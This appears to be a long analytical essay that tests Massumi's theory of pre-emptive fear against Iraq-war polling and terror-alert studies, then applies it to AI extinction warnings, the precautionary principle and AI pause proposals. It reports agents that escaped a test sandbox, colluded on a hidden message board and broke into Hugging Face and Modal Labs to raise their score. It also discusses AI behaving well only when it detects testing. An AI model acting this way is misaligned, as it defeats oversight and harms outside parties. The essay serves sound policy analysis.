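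Massumi wrote the 2005 text for a conference on biopolitics, and much of it describes how governments moved from managing economic confidence to managing fear. In 2010 he published an essay with the same main title in a collection on affect theory, and the argument later became a chapter of *Ontopower*. The later version focuses more on what kind of existence a threat has when nothing has happened. Mateus sums up the book's answer: "If we feel a threat, there was a threat."

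The two versions also explain the justification for the Iraq war differently. In 2005 Massumi thought the war depended on a false belief. The Bush administration had repeated its charge about weapons of mass destruction until most Americans believed it. His later explanation applies even to people who know there were no weapons. In July 2004 Bush conceded that nobody had found stockpiles, but said the invasion had been right because Saddam Hussein could have produced such weapons and passed them to terrorists. Massumi sees two conditionals here: the enemy *would* have attacked if he *could* have. Finding no weapons does not refute a claim about what Saddam would have done with them, and the invasion removed any chance of finding out. A threat that never materializes is therefore never disproved, and the action against it stays justified.

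This describes the rhetoric well but overstates how hard the claim was to refute with evidence. Claims about what someone would have done are difficult but not impossible to test. For example, Iraq had chemical weapons during the Gulf War of 1991 and did not use them against the American-led coalition, which suggests that Saddam could be deterred. A defender of the invasion might answer that secretly giving weapons to terrorists would have been less risky for him than using them openly, and evidence could favor either side of that dispute.

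### False beliefs about Iraq

Massumi wrote that the weapons became a fact for "the vast majority of Americans" before the war and during at least its first year. The best figures come from *Misperceptions, the Media and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and colleagues, 2003). The researchers, working for the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA) at the University of Maryland and the polling firm Knowledge Networks, ran seven polls between January and September 2003, with 8,634 respondents from a randomly recruited national panel.

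Before the war, large majorities did believe that Iraq had such weapons. The pollsters did not count this as a misperception, because it was common even among intelligence agencies. They concentrated on three beliefs that were clearly false after the invasion. Between June and September, 22 per cent of respondents thought American forces had found weapons of mass destruction, 49 per cent thought they had found clear evidence that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda, and 25 per cent thought most people in the world favoured the war. Of the 1,362 people who heard all three questions, 60 per cent held at least one of these beliefs. Support for the war rose steeply with the number of false beliefs:

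| False beliefs held | Share who supported the war |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three | 86% |

So Massumi was right that many Americans treated an unproven threat as a proven one, and that this was associated with support for the war. But the polls did not measure fear, and ordinary misinformation explains the results at least as well as fear does. On 30 May 2003, for example, Bush said of the banned weapons, "We found them," which misled anyone who believed him.

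The journal version of the study, *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, found that the strongest predictor of the false beliefs was an intention to vote for Bush, which multiplied the odds of holding at least one of them by 3.7. The next strongest was a person's main source of news. In the original report, 80 per cent of those who relied on Fox News held at least one false belief, against 23 per cent of those who relied on public broadcasting. These differences remained after the pollsters controlled for political attitudes. The article also notes that possible discoveries of weapons made headlines, but the failure of those leads did not. Someone who saw only the headlines could reasonably conclude that at least one lead had led to weapons. This resembles what Massumi says about the flour, but it involves only what people read and remember.

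Evidence did change some minds. The share who thought the weapons had been found fell from 34 per cent in May to 23 per cent in late June, when the press was discussing their absence. It fell again, to 15 per cent, after news coverage of an interim report by the weapons inspector David Kay. In November, according to PIPA's *Americans Reevaluate Going to War with Iraq* (2003), 55 per cent thought the government had gone to war on incorrect assumptions. The share who held the belief about al-Qaeda did not fall in the same way.

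The table raises a further problem for the 2010 argument. If a felt threat justified the war whatever the facts, support should not have depended much on whether people thought soldiers had found anything. Yet fewer than a quarter of people who held none of the false beliefs supported the war. The false beliefs may have led people to support the war, or people who already supported it may have adopted beliefs that made them comfortable with it. In both cases, people seem to have wanted evidence, even if the evidence they accepted was false.

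### Terror warnings and the president's approval

Robb Willer, then a graduate student in sociology at Cornell University, studied official alarms more directly by comparing terror alerts collected from the *Washington Post* with Gallup's figures on presidential approval (Cornell Daily Sun, *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval*, 2004). His data covered 26 warnings and 131 polls between February 2001 and May 2004, according to The New York Sun's *Election Desk*. Each warning raised Bush's approval by an average of 2.75 percentage points the following week, according to a university press release reproduced on the blog Southerly Buster (2004). Willer controlled for events such as the start of the Iraq war and the capture of Saddam, but not for good economic news, and he could not tell how long the effect lasted.

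If the result is right, a warning can help a president whether or not an attack follows, which is roughly what Massumi would expect. But Willer measured approval, not fear. His own explanation was that a threat from foreigners makes Americans identify more with one another and with their leader. A simpler possibility is that voters who trust the president on terrorism have reason to value the president more when they hear that terrorism has become more likely. A false warning would work on these voters as well as a true one, but only because they believed it, which would be ordinary deception.

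Other researchers did not find the effect. Davis and Silver (2004), in *The Threat of Terrorism, Presidential Approval, and the 2004 Election*, used two national surveys and a series of surveys in Michigan, and found that alerts made people more concerned about another attack but did not change their approval of Bush. They also found that the people most worried about terrorism were more likely than others to approve of Bush soon after 11 September, but less likely to by the spring of 2004.

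Willer's later work supports the same conclusion. *The Threat of Terrorism and Support for the 2008 Presidential Candidates* (Willer and Adams, 2008) reports an experiment with 1,282 members of a national panel. Everyone rated two ordinary news stories, and about half also read a third, which said al-Qaeda was planning a massive attack on the United States. The third story raised concern about homeland security but did not change the overall balance of support between John McCain and Barack Obama. It did reduce support for McCain, whose policy on terrorism was close to Bush's, among political moderates, who made up 40 per cent of the sample. A similar alarm seems to have helped one politician in 2002 and hurt another in 2008, probably because people had changed their minds about the war on terror.

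Massumi's theory can accommodate Davis and Silver's result. His essay *Fear (The spectrum said)* discusses the colour-coded alert system that the American government introduced in March 2002. A shift from yellow to orange gave no information about who might attack, where or how, and he calls the alerts "signals without signification". He thought they could make a whole population nervous at once but could not control what each person did next. On this view, a warning might raise approval, lower it or leave it unchanged. Because the theory allows all three outcomes, Willer's 2.75 points are not evidence for it.

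It is also unclear whether fear is the emotion at work. Psychologists had long assumed that fear pushes people towards strong leaders, but *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, says that earlier studies had not tested this by measuring emotion. The research it reports, *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"* (2025), attributes the rightward shift after Islamist attacks to anger, based on three experiments with 2,395 participants. Warnings also don't reliably frighten people. Mueller (2018), in *Risk, Reaction, Elite Cues, and Perceived Threat*, notes that Americans accepted the threat of terrorism but ignored people who wanted them to fear genetically modified food.

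### Leys's objection

The historian Ruth Leys made the best-known criticism of this approach in 2011. She argued that Massumi and other affect theorists separate feeling from belief, because in their account the body reacts before meanings, intentions and reasons can make a difference. Leys thought the psychological experiments they relied on did not show this. She also disliked the political consequence that if two people differ over a war only in their feelings, and not in their beliefs, neither can be mistaken and they have nothing to argue about.

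The flour alert supports her argument. White powder frightened people in 2005 because they knew that someone had posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. The same powder on a baker's apron would not have frightened them. The fear at the airport therefore included a belief that the powder might be anthrax, which a laboratory test corrected within a day.

Massumi's best defence is that he does not separate the two as cleanly as Leys says. In *Fear (The spectrum said)*, he follows the psychologist William James, who held that we feel afraid because we run, not the other way round. But he also denies that the bodily reaction can be separated from the idea of the emotion. His example, also from James, is a person who once fainted at the sight of blood and now feels faint watching the preparations for an operation. The reaction is physical, yet it depends on what the person has learned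 to expect. A review of his *Politics of Affect* in Open! (2015) similarly reports that for Massumi political thought is always mixed with affect.

This reply is reasonable, but it requires Massumi to give up his more striking claims. In the same essay, he writes that the government could now trigger reactions "without proof, without persuasion". If fear always contains some thought, proof and persuasion can still influence it. That leaves a more modest theory, that alarm makes people act before they have checked and makes them less careful about checking later. This theory is easier to believe and leaves room for laboratory research.

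### Warnings of extinction from AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it. Some critics think such warnings work much as Massumi describes. In their view, important people repeat claims about a future danger that nobody has seen, and the repetition affects policy whether or not the danger exists.

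Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, give the most systematic version of this criticism. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. At least two of them read each one. They found that many of the papers compare AI with human rivals, and that a considerable number assume AI will become conscious or develop a will of its own. Many calculate probabilities and dates for events that have never happened, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesswork look precise. Stories of a sudden loss of control suggest there is little time to act. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

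They also describe effects on government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. A Californian bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, aimed at harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The phrase resembles the language of the 2002 National Security Strategy. In Massumi's terms, the bill addresses a threat that has not yet taken form.

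But the review's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that the extinction scenarios are "wishful worries" that policymakers should not treat as a priority. The review found that many academic papers argue for these scenarios badly, but a badly argued claim can still be true. It also acknowledges that its databases leave out part of the debate. The search did not cover preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work on how AI systems behave first appears.

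*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) applies the criticism more widely. It compares one text each from people who warn of extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It concludes that all three groups tell stories that narrow governments' choices. One text is weak evidence about a whole group, but the comparison does show that people who want no regulation also depend on a future nobody has seen.

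The first argument against the critics is that the warnings come with reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose text Oldenburg and Papyshev used for the first group, argues that AI will surpass human intelligence, have its own goals that conflict with ours, and take control and resources from people in pursuit of those goals. A reader can reject any of these steps and say why, but the orange alert gave no reasons to dispute.

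Both sides can also examine incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and left records that outside investigators could study. The break-in bears on one premise, that AI agents will sometimes do harmful things nobody asked them to do. But a break-in is far from extinction, and the steps between them still rest on argument.

A third reply is about how much proof people need. *Big bang, low bar* answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead. The paper's principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is a sound reason to pay attention, but as a reason for drastic action it has the same weakness as the worst-case argument for invading Iraq, because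 the action may carry a small risk of disaster too.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Critics often add that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments during 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various possible outcomes of AI.

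The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. One result in the second experiment supported the critics' view. The same kind of headline lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

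The simple version of the distraction claim therefore looks wrong, at least for a reader who has just seen a few headlines. It may still be right about institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can debate two bills in the same hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and says the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

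### Would any evidence lower the alarm?

The disputes over Iraq and AI suggest judging a warning by whether any evidence could make the people who give it less alarmed. The warning at Montreal met this standard, because the authorities had a laboratory test that could come out either way and they accepted the result. When no weapons turned up in Iraq, however, defenders of the war switched from claiming that Saddam had them to claiming that he could have had them.

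Probability theory makes the test more exact. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a country has hidden weapons. If the weapons exist, each search has a 50 per cent chance of missing them, and if they don't exist, every search finds nothing. After one empty search, the official should lower the estimate to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), or about 67 per cent. After three independent empty searches, it should be about 33 per cent. But if the official insists that the weapons are hidden too well for any search to find, the estimate stays at 80 per cent however many searches find nothing, and Massumi's account of a threat that nobody can disprove fits exactly.

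If finding a threat would increase alarm, a proper search that finds nothing must reduce it, at least a little. An official who would have treated a single missile as proof of a threat must count a hundred empty warehouses as some evidence against one. Similarly, anyone who counts the Hugging Face break-in as evidence of danger from AI should count it as evidence of safety when similar agents get similar opportunities and don't take them.

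AI adds a difficulty because a system that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well during it, so good behaviour in tests may be likely whether or not the system is dangerous. This resembles the argument that the enemy would have acted if able, except that researchers can investigate it. They can check whether a system can tell tests from ordinary use, study its internal workings, and compare its behaviour when it appears to detect monitoring with its behaviour when it does not. If those checks kept finding no problems as systems became more capable, people should become less alarmed, and anyone who did not would no longer be relying on evidence.

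People who warn about AI differ on this. Bareis and colleagues cite the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the view that clear signs of human-level AI may appear only within two years of its arrival. For someone who holds this view, a decade without such signs is little reassurance. Another paper in their sample, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes agreeing in advance on early warning signs, like canaries in a coal mine. Their approach does better on the test because people can check whether the signs have appeared. Sceptics should also take the test by naming something that would make them more worried. Bareis and colleagues say that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, which, if true, counts equally against confident alarm and confident reassurance.

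A warning that fails the test may still be true, because failing shows that the person giving it has stopped responding to evidence, not that the danger is absent. True warnings also spread through fear and repetition, so spreading that way shows little about whether a warning is false. The anthrax letters of 2001 also contained white powder and led to closed buildings, frightened people and constant news coverage, and they killed five people. Every step that Massumi describes at Montreal would have happened in the same order if the powder had been anthrax. The officials there could not tell by looking whether it was, and after 2001 they had good reason to close the airport until they knew.

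## Pausing AI development and the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the rule that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are sure of it. Lawyers have argued for decades over how much evidence justifies such action and what would allow it to end. The airport in Montreal could reopen once a laboratory had tested the powder, but nobody has a comparable test for an AI system that doesn't exist yet. People who want to pause AI development therefore have to say how much evidence justifies a halt and what would let the work resume.

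### The principle in two official texts

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at the UN's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is weaker than many summaries of it. Governments still choose the measures, which must be worth their cost, and the principle covers only damage to the environment.

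The European Commission set out its rules for using the precautionary principle in a communication of February 2000. Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation could not determine the risk with enough certainty. The measure they choose must be proportionate to the level of protection they want. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but the Commission warned against aiming for zero risk. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing. Every precautionary measure is provisional, because officials must review it as new evidence arrives.

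The Commission took a middle position on the burden of proof. European law already treated medicines, pesticides and food additives as dangerous until the manufacturer showed otherwise. For other products, the Commission let officials place the burden of proof on the producer case by case but declined to make this a general rule.

Most AI developers need nobody's permission to train a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer. OpenAI conceded that the safety arguments could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at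 each level of capability.

### Sunstein's objection and Gardiner's conditions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both carry some risk of serious harm. Long drug trials protect patients from harmful medicines, but some people die waiting for good ones. A government that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The harm a new technology might do is easier to notice than the harm that continues without it.

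The objection applies to AI with little change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If so, people would die during a long pause whom AI could have saved, and a strict precautionary rule would forbid both the pause and further development.

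The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered objections of this kind in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when the principle applies. His version uses a rule called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for daily life this is absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. Adapting an argument of John Rawls, Gardiner thought it reasonable only under four conditions:

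1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that those people cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic and not merely conceivable.

The first condition holds for AI. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to near certainty, and there are no similar past cases that could settle the matter. Critics such as Bareis and colleagues, who call the published probabilities guesswork, in effect agree that the condition is met.

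Whether people care little about the extra gains depends on how long a pause lasts and what it covers. In a six-month pause, a healthy person would lose little of what AI might eventually bring, but a dying patient could lose everything. Under a permanent ban, everyone would lose all of the gains. Gardiner's version of the principle therefore supports short pauses more strongly than long ones, and a pause on the most powerful systems more strongly than one on all AI.

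The third condition requires comparing the options. The worst outcome is extinction if every developer continues, and also if one company or country stops alone, because a less careful rival may build the same system. Maximin therefore gives no reason to prefer stopping alone to carrying on. If everyone stops, the worst outcome looks like a delay in cures and economic growth, which humanity would survive. So the argument favours a pause that binds all developers, provided that governments can enforce it without causing another catastrophe, such as a tyranny that nobody could remove.

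People disagree most about whether superintelligence is a realistic threat. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and some researchers doubt that anyone will soon. The Hugging Face break-in showed only that AI agents will do harm without being asked to, which is a smaller claim.

### A legal duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal obligation to act on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They contend that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, which binds states even without a treaty on AI, and that it extends to threats to human existence. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect life. On this argument, a state would be failing in that duty if it let developers run an uncertain risk of human extinction without regulating them. Existing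 laws do not fulfil this duty because they deal with narrower matters such as consumer safety and privacy. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI but does not directly address the risk of extinction.

The first step of this argument is the most open to challenge, because the precautionary principle's status in international law is unsettled. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on hormone-treated beef, declined to decide whether it had become a general principle of international law. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a "trend" towards making it customary law. Applying it to software as well as fisheries and chemicals would extend it further. Even if states had a duty to regulate AI, they could try to meet it with compulsory testing or licences instead of a pause.

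### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted labs and outside experts to use it to write shared safety rules. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Druzin and colleagues note that no pause took place.

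Amodei now thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei heads a company that would have had to stop, so he has an interest in this judgement. But the comparison does expose a weakness in the letter, which set its threshold at the best model on the market rather than at any known danger.

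The same institute organised a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could do it safely and controllably. This would leave most AI development alone, but it would be far harder to end than a pause lasting a set number of months. Scientists might never agree, and the prohibition would then become permanent without anybody having decided that it should. Regulators would also struggle to tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so they would need something easier to measure, such as computing power.

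### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pauses

An incident in July 2026 achieved what the letters had not. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. The evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

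OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a slowdown and, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), shifted resources towards safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the break-in as one reason and, as the other, early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework.

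OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the next, broader pause, when the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Including evaluation was sensible because the July break-in had happened during a test, so a pause on training alone would not have prevented it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was not satisfied with its protection against unauthorised behaviour.

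Pausing after an incident has a practical advantage because engineers have a specific fault to repair. Once they know how a model reached the internet, they can close that route and check that it stays closed, and OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. The signatories of the 2023 letter had no such fault to fix. But a policy of waiting for incidents works only if people survive the first serious one, and the Rio text exists because some damage cannot be undone. Amodei thinks that agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

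OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. An airline that grounds its own planes after a crash deserves some credit, but passengers would usually want an outside inspector to approve the repairs.

### Preparing to pause

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying the world might need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future".

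This request looks like preparedness, because it is for a capacity that people would build now and use later. Unlike a rest centre for floods, though, tools for a pause would stop the process before it caused damage. They might include ways for one country to check that another has stopped training, or a legal power to order a halt. The letter is therefore best described as a call for preparedness that serves precaution, since using these tools would be a precautionary act.

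The combination makes sense if a pause may have to start quickly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments do not lay the groundwork in advance, they will be unable to co-ordinate or will have to use much worse methods. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on this approach, since someone who expects that a pause will never be needed can still want the ability to pause.

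Preparation could become a substitute for stopping. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the US government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the order cheaper and more effective. Their simplest option is a temporary pause that would require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Inspectors could check compliance fairly easily, because any training would break the rule. They regard the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

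Their preferred long-term rule would cap the risk itself, as judged by independent assessors. They give the example of a limit of 1 per cent existential risk a month. That would allow a risk of about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²), which few people would accept from any other industry. The European Commission's idea of a chosen level of protection is useful here because an explicit limit at least lets the public see how much danger its government has agreed to.

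### What company leaders promised in September 2026

On 3 September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing and to keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026). They did not explain how to compare the two, which have no common unit.

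Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the heads of rival companies had endorsed it, and Berkowitz wrote that industry leaders had "vowed to limit themselves". The actual promises were smaller. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI, but also that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan had three steps:

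1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these statements specified a rate, a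 date or a model to be delayed.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. OpenAI did pause eight days after the essay, but in response to an incident. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country, exempt from competition law, would set the rules for everyone.

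The White House meeting on 29 September produced an accord rather than a slowdown. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, with six companies agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

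By November, Amodei (2026) was explicitly distinguishing pacing AI development from pausing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Evaluators had started work at the company, and Amodei now wanted legislation that included a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

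On 12 November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If those warnings help the plaintiffs win, executives elsewhere will have a reason to keep quiet about the dangers they see.

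### How the proposals compare

| Proposal or pause | Trigger | Scope | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training at all labs | At least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | The prospect of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | A possible future need | Tools for slowing down, with no halt | None |
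| OpenAI's August pause | The break-in and Astra's possible cyber ability | Some reinforcement learning at one company | Two weeks |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | AI that speeds up AI research, and the break-in | The rate of progress, with no halt | Enough time to make models safe, as outside evaluators confirm |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model's internet access | Training and evaluation of one company's most capable models | The company's confidence in new safeguards |
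| Lawsuit, November 2026 | Company leaders' warnings | The most advanced models of five companies | For a court to decide |

Most of these proposals count as precaution under the four sorting questions. Their supporters want to act after someone has identified a danger but before it becomes irreversible, and they want to constrain AI development rather than start something new. They also acknowledge the downsides. Altman, for example, made an argument about proportion when he said that safety measures have "significant costs" and argued that slowing down would be worth them.

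The proposals differ more in how specifically they identify the threat. OpenAI's September pause dealt with a particular model that had reached the internet. The 2025 statement concerns a kind of system that nobody has built and whose behaviour nobody can describe in detail. That brings it closer to pre-emption, although its signatories propose to stop an activity, whereas a government that pre-empts a threat sets off events of its own.

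Self-imposed pauses also fit less well with Anderson's description of precaution as a decision made from outside a process to halt it in time. A court order or a law would fit that description, but a company that suspends its own training is regulating itself. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution made a similar point about the evaluators, calling such measures "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish the terms.

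### Costs and benefits of restraint

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) examines in more detail what a slowdown could gain and lose. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The case for restraint starts with the time that safety research takes. If developers need two years to learn how to control the next generation of AI but build it in one, they will not yet know how to control it. Using AI to do the research shortens the time needed but does not reduce it to zero. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who accepts that this situation is realistic but opposes all restraint has in effect adopted the position that "our plan is to die" if it occurs.

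This argument is strongest for having the option to stop, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". It is weaker for stopping at any given moment, because several things can go wrong:

- Countries that enforce a pause together may concentrate power over AI in a few hands.
- Democracies that slow down may lose ground to authoritarian states.
- A badly timed pause may provoke a political backlash and gain no safety.
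- Unused progress may build up during a pause and then arrive all at once, before society has adapted.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Countries that wanted to approve new systems jointly would have to test them jointly, which would be hard without sharing the algorithms that each wants to keep secret. A treaty that stopped all development could therefore be easier to sign than one that said when it could resume, which is the 2025 statement's end-condition problem on an international scale.

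Delaying AI also postpones its benefits. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, while extinction would kill everyone. By a rough calculation that counts each death equally and considers only people now alive, a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 30 million / 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

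For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, a year's delay would need to remove only a twenty-fifth of it to be justified, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should oppose the delay even if it removed all of it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. The calculation turns Sunstein's deadlock into a question about numbers, but it requires an estimate of how much a year would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could now reduce it greatly, because current models are good subjects for safety research. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the effect.

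### If rivals continue

The most common objection is that a pause only helps whoever ignores it. Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the international co-operation a pause would need was "highly unrealistic". Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepts part of the objection and holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

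A leading country can slow down for longer without losing its lead if its rival's progress depends on its own. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Suppose American companies have a lead of *L* months and slow down by *s* months, which delays their rivals by a fraction *d* of *s*. The lead shrinks by (1 − *d*) × *s* and disappears when *s* = *L* / (1 − *d*). With a six-month lead and no dependence, the lead disappears after a slowdown of six months. If half of the delay passes on to rivals, it disappears after twelve. Better protection against theft would lower *d*, so it would preserve the American lead in a race, but a unilateral slowdown would then delay rivals less.

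Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety draws others into a faster race. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but believes the example Anthropic sets justifies the acceleration.

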